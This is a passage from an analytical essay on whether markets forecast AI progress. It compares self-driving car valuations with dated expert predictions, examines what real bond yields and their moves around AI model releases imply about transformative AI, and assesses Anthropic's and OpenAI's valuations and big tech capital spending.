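Analysts' estimates were less accurate than the prices investors paid. If Waymo had been worth $175 billion in August 2018, it would have to be worth $387 billion by December 2026 to give its owners a return of 10% a year. That is nearly three times the price under discussion.

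### A revenue forecast that needs a miracle

In 2018, UBS forecast that Waymo would take in $114 billion in 2030, which is still four years away. Even if Waymo brought in all of its Alphabet division's revenue, about $1.5 billion a year, that revenue would have to nearly triple every year to reach the forecast. Waymo's own revenue is much smaller. Sacra estimates that it was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, and even starting from $400 million, it would have to quadruple every year.

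Waymo plans to grow about that fast until the end of 2027, expanding its fleet fivefold, as DiMauro reported. If revenue grew in proportion, to about $2 billion a year, it would still have to nearly quadruple in each of the next three years to reach the UBS figure. If revenue only doubled every year from 2026, it would reach $6.4 billion in 2030, about 6% of the UBS figure.

Yet the valuation that UBS drew from this forecast was more accurate than the forecast itself. Its central estimate of $75 billion, increased by 10% a year, comes to about $170 billion in December 2026. Waymo has raised about $27 billion since 2020, and subtracting that from the $140 billion valuation under discussion leaves about $113 billion, two thirds of the $170 billion. UBS was far too optimistic about revenue in 2030, but investors today are paying for growth that they expect mostly after 2030. A valuation can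 therefore look reasonable years later even though the forecast behind it has failed.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Forecasters with no shares to sell are a useful comparison. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars and other technologies, and he has publicly scored them every January since. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year. He went through the list again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

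| Driverless taxi service | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| In 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served 5 in 2025 and 15 by October 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo had 15 cities and listed 15 more as next |
| In one major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the area | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 |

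Brooks's dates were much more accurate than the executives'. He was nearly right about when the first service would start, and right that reaching ten cities would take until at least 2025. His prediction for fifty cities also seems likely to hold, since Waymo would still be well short even if it opened in all fifteen of its next cities. In May 2019, after Musk promised a million robotaxis, Brooks correctly predicted that Tesla would have none at the end of 2020.

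His largest error was in the other direction. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he described in his last prediction, eight years before the date he gave. He does not count this as a plain miss, because people at Waymo can advise a car when it gets stuck, and he thinks everyone in 2018 expected cars that needed no such help.

That defence is weaker than it looks, because the conditions he listed in 2019 for calling something an autonomous taxi did not mention remote helpers. He listed three: no human safety driver, members of the public who choose the destination and pay, and regular streets shared with human drivers. Waymo met all three in October 2020.

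Human interventions do matter for profit, however. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 traffic lights that were out. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business is profitable. His objection is a good reason to doubt Waymo's future margins, but it is weak evidence that the service hasn't arrived.

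A "no earlier than" forecast is also easy to get right. It fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who always named a distant year would look accurate for decades. Brooks gave no probabilities, so it is impossible to tell how confident he was or to score him against someone who did. He can also be too sceptical about the near term. In January 2026 he thought that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". By December it was carrying passengers in two Texas cities, though in small numbers.

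### Paul Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets. Some had the stricter condition that the service cover more than half of the commutes in each city.

He lost, since in his view only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. Cruise was also running cars in San Francisco and Austin, but with waiting lists and limits on hours or area. He had put the chance of ten cities at 60% in April 2016 and lowered it to under 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40% would have been reasonable on the evidence of 2016, and 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%.

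His next forecast was much more accurate. In July 2023 he expected that in about two and a half years, or by early 2026, the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. Waymo served six metropolitan areas that February and fifteen cities by late October, so it probably passed ten within months of his date. But this forecast was easier than guessing in 2016 when a driverless service would start, because by 2023 he could watch one spread.

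After losing, Christiano denied that the industry had been wildly overoptimistic. Most people he met in technology and research had thought his 50% estimate too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars had called it crazy. The high valuations did not change his mind, because even a modest chance of success could justify them.

The valuation formula supports him on the last point if the payoff from success is large enough. Suppose success would create companies worth a total of $1 trillion after ten years. At a 10% discount rate, the $80 billion basket of 2021 would be fairly priced if the chance of success were 21%. Waymo's $30 billion valuation would need only an 8% chance of the same payoff. Morgan Stanley's $175 billion valuation would need more than a modest chance, at 45%.

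The implied chance of success is much higher if success is worth less. Goldman Sachs's forecast for the American market implied, on the assumptions used earlier, that Waymo might be worth $134 billion in 2035. An investor who expected that in 2021 would have needed an 85% chance of success to justify paying $30 billion. Christiano is right that the valuations do not prove that investors were overoptimistic, but they cannot show that investors were realistic either, because the same price fits both an 8% and an 85% chance of success.

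His evidence about experts has a similar limit. He heard from people he happened to meet, and only those who thought he was wrong would take his bets. Accepting an even-odds bet also shows only that someone puts the chance below 50%, which could mean 40% or 4%. If the engineers he spoke to were typical, the executives' public timelines were much more optimistic than their own industry's expectations, and an investor in 2016 would have learned more from a few private conversations with engineers than from the announcements or the prices.

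## What bond markets say about transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

The valuations of self-driving companies depended on which company would win as well as on when the cars would work. Government bonds avoid the problem of picking a winner, because their payments do not depend on any company's profits. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used bonds to test whether investors expected transformative AI, and concluded that they did not. Bond yields have risen substantially since then, and later research has made them harder to interpret.

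A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond until the borrower repays it. The payments are fixed in advance, so a higher price means a lower yield. Some governments also issue inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The American ones are called TIPS, and their yields measure the real interest rate fairly directly.

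### Why riches and extinction both raise interest rates

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them have none, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Either investors thought that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were badly underestimating it. Chow and colleagues were most confident about the near future, arguing that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

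The argument has since become more cautious. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) recommends watching real rates to forecast AI, and lists cases where the method could fail. It defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. A December 2024 abstract, reposted by Climateer Invest (2025), describes a study of using prices to forecast the "likelihood" of such AI. The June 2026 version also allows for uncertainty. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that if AI makes people less sure of their future income, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

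### Deriving the interest rate

Suppose a person consumes C this year and expects to consume C(1 + g) next year. An extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to C^−γ, so if γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar.

By giving up a dollar now, the person can buy a bond that pays 1 + r dollars next year. They discount next year's enjoyment at a rate ρ because they are impatient, and they have a chance δ of being dead by then. They are content to hold the bond when the cost of giving up the dollar equals the expected benefit:

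C^−γ = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × [C(1 + g)]^−γ / (1 + ρ)

C cancels out. Taking logarithms, and treating each rate as compounding continuously, gives:

r = ρ + γg + δ

If bonds paid less than this, people would try to sell them and spend the money, pushing prices down and yields up until investors were willing to hold them. Economists call the formula without δ the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. A yearly extinction risk of one percentage point has the same effect as an extra point of growth, so we could not tell from a high rate alone whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

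### How likely AI must be before yields move

Investors are not certain about AI, and uncertainty weakens the signal a great deal. Suppose they think that growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% from year 15 onwards. If growth stays at 2%, a dollar due in 30 years is worth 40.7 cents today. If the boom comes, people will be so rich by then that the same dollar is worth only 0.6 cents today. The bond's price is the average of the two, weighted by the chance p of a boom:

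P = (1 − p) × e^−(0.03 × 30) + p × e^−(0.03 × 15 + 0.31 × 15)

With a 10% chance of a boom, the price is 36.7 cents and the yield is 3.35%.

| Chance of a boom from year 15 | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% |

A 10% chance of the largest boom in history barely moves the 30-year yield, because a bond can lose no more than its whole value. Even if the dollar were worthless after the boom, a 10% chance of it would cut the bond's price by only 10%. A company's price has no upper limit. If the boom would make a company worth twenty times as much today, a 10% chance of it nearly triples the price.

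Bonds can give a better indication than shares of when investors expect a boom, because governments sell them in many lengths. In the example, the ten-year bond repays its holders before the boom, so its yield stays at 3% whatever they believe, while longer yields rise. If investors were confident of a boom, the maturity at which yields began to rise would show when they expected it. With a 10% chance, the gap between ten-year and 20-year yields is only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily have another cause, such as the "term premium", the extra return investors often demand for tying up their money for longer.

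### Whether growth really raises interest rates

The formula is only useful if real rates follow expected growth in practice. To test this, Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries. They compared the growth forecasts with real rates, which they measured using yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and ordinary yields minus forecast inflation elsewhere. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk from the yields.

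In countries and years where expected consumption growth was one percentage point higher, real yields on inflation-linked bonds were 0.65 points higher. In the larger but rougher data on ordinary bonds, the difference was 0.19 points. Changes over time gave similar results. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53.

These results support the direction of the effect, and they imply a γ of about 0.5 rather than the 1 used in the example. Growth of 30% would then mean a real rate of about 17%, which would still be extraordinary. But expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates. Chow and colleagues also excluded forecast changes of more than half a point between surveys, so applying their estimates to a jump of 28 points is an extrapolation. Other economists have found a weak or negative link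 between growth and real rates, often using shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation.

The evidence on mortality comes mainly from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where more people feared nuclear war, though with so few countries this is only suggestive.

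Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth takes different forms, and that in the formula it raises rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, a rich person may value the next dollar as much as a poor person does now. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues acknowledged both exceptions in 2023. Neither exception applies to extinction risk, which raises rates in every model they examined.

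Uncertainty can also cancel the effect of growth. If growth follows a normal bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), the formula gains a term:

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²Var(g)

With γ at 1, an extra point of expected growth leaves the real rate unchanged if the standard deviation of growth also rises from near zero to about 14 points. AI could plausibly increase both.

### Real rates since 2022

The original argument relied on low rates, and American real rates are no longer low.

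| Date | Bond | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 10-year | 1.6% |
| 19 February 2026 | 30-year | 2.47% |
| 31 March 2026 | 30-year | 2.75% |
| 20 August 2026 | 30-year | 2.97% |
| 2 December 2026 | 10-year | 2.91% |

The February and August auction results come from Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), which called the August figure the highest in nearly 25 years. The December figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

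In the worked example, yields would rise by half a point, as they did between February and August, if investors raised the chance of a boom from zero to 14%. But there are more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch mostly blamed the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by the government and companies. PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* (2026) attributed 0.38 points of the 0.51-point rise in ordinary ten-year yields during the war's first three months to changed expectations about short-term interest rates, and the rest to a higher term premium.

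AI may be raising yields through corporate borrowing, which has little to do with households' saving. Technology companies were spending $750 billion to $850 billion a year by June 2026, according to an investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), and they were borrowing much of what they needed. Rates rise when more borrowers compete for the same savings. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that the effect on government bonds is limited, because investors have begun to treat the companies' debt as riskier and so as less of a substitute for those bonds. Any such effect mostly reflects a few companies' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

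Halperin still thinks bond investors do not expect a boom soon. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, he said that the 30-year real rate was high for recent decades but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He called the test a "gut check" on whether investors expect growth as high as 10% or 30%, and thought expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

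If ordinary conditions justify a 30-year real rate of 3%, none of the August yield can be attributed to AI. If they justify 2%, the yield is consistent with about a one-in-four chance of an AI boom within 15 years. Nobody knows the ordinary rate to within a percentage point, so the level of yields is enough to rule out a near-certain boom in that period, but not to distinguish a negligible chance from a substantial one.

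### Yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi avoided the problem of the ordinary rate by studying changes in yields. If investors care about transformative AI, yields should move when news about it arrives. The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

Bond yields fell on average from 30 trading days before an AI model's release to 30 days after it, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years by about 2%. The decline typically began 10 to 15 days before the release, possibly because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

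Many other things moved yields in these years, so Andrews and Farboodi had to check whether the pattern was a coincidence. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025 alone, and their windows overlapped, so they used a regression that treated each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They then ran two main tests. In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates. This test assumes that companies' release dates are effectively random within a year. The second avoids that assumption by shifting the whole calendar of releases along the history of yields by up to 199 trading days, to see whether the yield changes around the real dates stand out.

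Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news from bad, using forecasts from the website Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had nothing to do with yields. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted them for the number of different bonds they tested.

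| Test and window | All 30 releases | 17 that shortened forecasts | 13 that lengthened forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates, 30 days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted calendar, 15 days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted calendar, 30 days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the releases that shortened forecasts. In the shorter window, releases that brought the forecast date forward by more also tended to come with larger falls in yields. That link disappeared in the longer window.

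The result also held up under several checks. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 and investors rushed into safe bonds, which could have explained the fall in yields around its release, but dropping that or any other single date made little difference. With two or three dates dropped, yields still fell around the good-news releases, though some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi also compared the falls with yield changes around central bank meetings, technology conferences and government bond auctions, and found them unusual at long maturities.

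This is good evidence that yields change around AI releases, though 17 events in three years is a small sample, and the result is much clearer in the shorter window than in the longer one.

### How a fall in yields came to mean "no"

By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, good news about AI should raise yields, but these yields fell. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), interpreted its results with a similar model, in which a fall means investors expect less growth or think that either "doom" or "bliss" has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi titled the September 2025 version "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", and many readers took the answer to be no. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* described the usual reading as "bad news for AI optimism".

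In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi instead ask whether investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They conclude that investors do, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. They leave open what investors expect transformative AI to do.

Summaries have often gotten the direction of these changes wrong. Bond prices rose and yields fell around releases, but some summaries say prices fell. In the model, falling yields mean lower odds of an AI apocalypse, because people who expect to die do not want to hold bonds. Blockworks wrote that falling yields could mean higher odds.

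The simple model also gives implausible results. If γ is 2, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases, which is most of a 2% growth rate. If growth expectations did not change, each release must have lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points, or 2.93 points in total, so the chance must have started at 2.93% or higher. An investor who put it at 2.93% in November 2022 would have expected a 59% chance of utopia or extinction within 30 years, and would then have ruled both out during three years of rapid AI progress. News between releases may have pushed beliefs the other way, but it is more likely that the model leaves something out.

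It also does not easily explain why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that few releases were truly disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2040 was consistently above 95% by late 2023. The forecast fell around only one of the 13 "bad" releases and rose around three. Investors may have learned from the bad releases that AI was still advancing, only a little more slowly than they had thought.

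### Other reasons for yields to fall

Three groups of economists have proposed ways in which good news about AI could lower yields.

Caleb Maresca argues that AI could lower interest rates because its gains would be unequal. In the model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people who determine the price of safe bonds may depend on wages, and they save more if they expect their wages to fall. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, someone who expects their consumption to shrink by 2% a year would accept a real return of −1%, however fast the economy was growing. This explanation holds only if shareholders don't borrow enough against their future wealth to push rates back up.

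The conclusion depends heavily on the details of the model. A year earlier, Maresca (2025) found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, people's share of AI's future earnings depends on how wealthy they are when it arrives, so everyone competes to build up wealth beforehand. As a result, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

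Ricardo Caballero's explanation is that the rich save a larger share of their income. If AI makes wealthy investors wealthier, they will save more, partly in safe assets such as government bonds. But the timing in his model, from *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), does not fit a quick fall in yields very well. Optimism first raises the real rate because companies want money to build with, and the rate is lower only after the economy has accumulated much more capital. A long-term yield reflects expected rates over both periods, so it could still fall at once if investors gave enough weight to the later one.

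The Two Cents, by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, looks at the government's finances instead. When the American economy grows faster, tax revenue rises a lot and spending rises little, so the government can repay its debts more easily. Using official budget estimates, the paper calculates that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points. In the 2025 study, yields fell by nine basis points in the 15 days around the releases. By the paper's estimate, each release needed to raise expected growth by only about a hundredth of a point to produce that fall, which is far easier to believe than the simple model's results.

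If this account were right, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper as investors decided that the government was more likely to repay, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. Investors would have to trust Congress to keep the extra revenue, even though tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The account also doesn't show that yields would stay low in a true boom, since Kung and colleagues themselves assume that real rates rise with growth.

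*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. Andrews and Farboodi mostly studied closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and run, bringing the total to 47 models. Fifteen days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower. Fifteen days after an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

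If yields were responding only to better AI, open and closed releases should have moved them in the same direction. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its country of origin explained the difference. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate the gains in a few companies and open ones to spread them, which would fit Maresca's theory. Open models may also encourage many more firms to borrow and invest. But in some of Björkegren's tests, the rise in yields after open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that shortened forecasts and those that lengthened them, the distinction that matters most in Andrews and Farboodi's study. The two studies used different models and dates, and settling the disagreement will probably require data from more releases.

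### Have enough bond investors thought about AI?

By 2026 bond traders were familiar with the question of transformative AI, which weakens the common objection that they focus on inflation and central banks and have never seriously considered it. The objection was more plausible in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, has since published its own study of 43 release days, *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. A measure of real rates five to ten years ahead had risen by about 100 basis points overall since January 2023, but had fallen by a total of about 100 basis points on the release days. PIMCO suggested that workers who fear for their jobs may be saving more.

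Robeco's *Divergent* (2026) describes a February 2026 poll in which nearly 60% of the economists surveyed thought AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Low expectations from people who have considered the question are a forecast, even if they turn out to be wrong. But a poll about the likely effect of AI may not reveal much about how people weigh a small chance of an extreme effect.

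The other form of the objection is that believers have too little money to move the price. Halperin mentions tens of billions of dollars that people in San Francisco have bet on rapid change. Even $50 billion would be less than 0.2% of the American government's debt, which is worth about $32 trillion. Technology companies have far more money. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the five largest American firms' capital spending at $380 billion in 2025, and argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But the firms are spending that money on data centres, and they affect bond yields mainly by borrowing.

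People who expect transformative AI can move bond prices without owning much of the market if they can persuade others or borrow to bet against it. Selling government bonds short is far easier than betting against Waymo was, and holding the position costs little. In early December 2026, a trader who sold a ten-year bond short owed a yield of 5.07% and could earn 4.86% by putting the proceeds into two-year bonds. The danger, as with other limits to arbitrage, is that the price moves the wrong way first. Between 5 October and 23 November, the ordinary 30-year yield fell from 5.66% to 5.30%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That raised the price of a 30-year bond by about 5%, so a fund that had bet ten times its capital against the bond would have lost about half of its money.

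Someone who expects an AI boom will also tend to buy shares rather than bet against bonds, because the right shares could earn them more. In the worked example, if everyone came to see a 10% chance of a boom, a trader who had sold the 30-year bond short would gain about 10%, while someone who owned shares in the right AI company would nearly triple their money. A trader who expects extinction can benefit only if other investors come to agree early enough for the trader to spend the profits.

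## What the self-driving record implies for AI company valuations

AI companies have prices of their own, which look like a more direct forecast of AI than bond yields. A sceptic could use the self-driving record to dismiss them:

1. Valuations of self-driving companies were market forecasts of capability.
2. They were badly wrong about timing.
3. AI company valuations are forecasts of the same kind.
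4. AI company valuations therefore deserve little weight as evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

The conclusion is roughly right, but the car record supports it less directly than this argument suggests.

### What the car valuations got wrong

Investors in self-driving companies were forecasting profit, which depended only partly on capability. Cruise's valuation rose to $30 billion after the company missed its launch date, and GM later closed Cruise partly because a rival had working self-driving cars.

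It is also unclear how wrong investors were about timing. Executives made the predictions that failed, and nobody paid the most inflated valuation, Morgan Stanley's $175 billion for Waymo. By December 2026, a stake in all four leading developers bought in 2021 was worth about a fifth less than it needed to be for a 10% yearly return. If delay alone explains the gap, investors were two and a half years too early. But the same calculation in October 2024, when Waymo's valuation was much lower, would have given almost eleven years. Because the estimate changed so much in two years, it is poor evidence of any particular error.

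People who inferred the state of the technology from the valuations of self-driving car companies were too optimistic in 2018 and too pessimistic in 2022, because a valuation combines several unknowns. If AI company valuations combine the same unknowns, people who infer AI capability from them are likely to make similar mistakes, though one industry is too little evidence to estimate how large those mistakes will be.

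### AI valuations in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company sold them at $83 each and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The shares rose on their first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

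OpenAI is still private and has had more trouble raising money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported that some investors reduced their commitments in October while AI shares were falling. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December.

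Anthropic and OpenAI both have far more revenue relative to their valuations than Waymo does. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion, according to its securities filing, and OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion. The table multiplies those figures by four and lists them beside two earlier valuations.

| Company | Valuation | Kind of figure | Revenue a year | Valuation divided by revenue |
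|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | First public share sale | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Funding round, not yet full | $40 billion | 31 |
| Mobileye, March 2017 | $15.3 billion | Purchase | $358 million | 43 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | $126 billion | Funding round | about $284 million | about 440 |

*Moat or Mirage* (2026), by the investment firm Research Affiliates, found that the leading AI laboratories were valued at a similar 20 to 35 times sales in July. It calculated that even with generous profit margins, they would be valued at 60 to more than 100 times earnings.

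Neither company makes a profit under standard accounting. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter was reportedly larger than its revenue. Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at its current rate. It must spend $70 billion of that within twelve months, which would use up most of what the share sale raised.

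A minority of enthusiasts could also, in principle, set Anthropic's share price, because the company sold only about 5% of its shares, roughly the fraction of Palm that 3Com sold during the internet boom in 2000. But buyers had to put up $81 billion, which makes it harder for a few optimists to support the price on their own. Some professionals stayed away, including an investment chief quoted by Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, who found the valuation "too rich" given the unknowns about competition and market size.

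### How much AI a $1.5 trillion price requires

Anthropic's valuation does not require transformative AI. For its owners to earn 10% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031. If investors then paid 25 times profit, it would need a profit of $97 billion. At a 20% profit margin, it would need revenue of $483 billion, which is seven times the current rate and requires growth of 48% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in its latest quarter alone. Revenue of $483 billion would be very large for one company but only about 1.5% of American output in 2026, so Anthropic could reach it in an otherwise ordinary economy.

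A very different set of beliefs leads to nearly the same price. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that transformative AI will make Anthropic worth $30 trillion in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, that chance alone is worth $1.16 trillion today, and the ordinary business would need to be worth only the remaining $340 billion. The share price therefore isn't enough to tell whether investors expect a very successful software company or are betting on a small chance of transformative AI.

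### Inferring growth from capital spending

Capital spending may be better evidence than share prices, because companies are putting their own money into buildings and chips they cannot easily resell. Wachter and Wachter added up the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
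| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and British railway construction at 7.3% in 1847.

Wachter and Wachter then ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even. They assume that the companies' $155 billion in 2022 just replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, which implies that they owned $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion. If K is the amount of equipment they now want, they must first buy K minus the $465 billion of old equipment that still works, and then replace a quarter of K in each of the next three years:

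K − 465 + 3 × 0.25K = 2,452

K comes to $1,667 billion, 2.7 times the original amount. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen 2.7-fold. The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the total spending, and no company has given formal guidance for that year. If 2027 spending stayed at the 2026 level instead, the implied rise in productivity would be 2.4-fold.

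A single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider two further jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, which would raise the gain to 58 points. They give each a 50% chance because that is the greatest possible uncertainty. The high end of their range therefore comes from an assumption, since the spending data support only the first jump.

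Their estimate for the years after 2030 relies on share prices. Subtracting the stock market's dividend yield of 1.06% from a discount rate of about 8% leaves expected dividend growth of about 7% a year, which a 4% yearly chance of another jump would produce. The discount rate includes a 5% reward for the risk of owning shares, but nobody can observe the reward investors actually want. If it is only 3%, the yearly chance falls by about a third, to 2.7%.

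Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as those at the companies that buried unused fibre were. The same method would have predicted record profits from the record construction of British railways in 1847. Three years later, the industry earned about 2.6% on its capital. They also warn that companies in a winner-take-all race may each build as though they will win. To test this, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The spending still implied a productivity jump, ranging from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, so it cannot be explained solely by each company expecting to win.

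*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also treats investment as an implicit forecast. Sarma and colleagues compare current investment with the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, which received about $500 million over a decade. Big technology companies now spend several hundred times that amount every year. But Sarma and colleagues warn of circularity, because the companies that invest most also make many of the boldest predictions. A company that sees only a modest chance of transformative AI may still invest heavily if it fears that a competitor will build it first. The largest companies may also have few other attractive uses for so much cash.

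Other figures that seem to confirm the boom are also partly circular. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. Much of that revenue comes from the technology companies' capital spending, so treating the two figures as separate evidence counts the same decisions twice.

High valuations may also help bring about what they forecast. In the July 2026 version of his model, Caballero argues that a period of optimism can fund enough AI equipment to change the economy permanently, even if valuations later fall. In the model, investors who priced AI soberly from the start would never have financed the transition. If he is right, a valuation could be mistaken when investors make it and still help the technology arrive.

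### Why share prices can mislead even if investors are right

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to forecast AI, but thought that using share prices to do so was "simply futile". Their essay *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* gives four reasons, none of which depends on investors being foolish.

Most importantly, shares pay off only if AI goes well. If AI causes human extinction, every share is worthless, so the price might not change if investors became both more certain of transformative AI and more afraid of it. AI companies may also keep little of the profit, because they have promised to limit it or because governments take it. OpenAI had a cap on investors' profits when the essay appeared in 2023.

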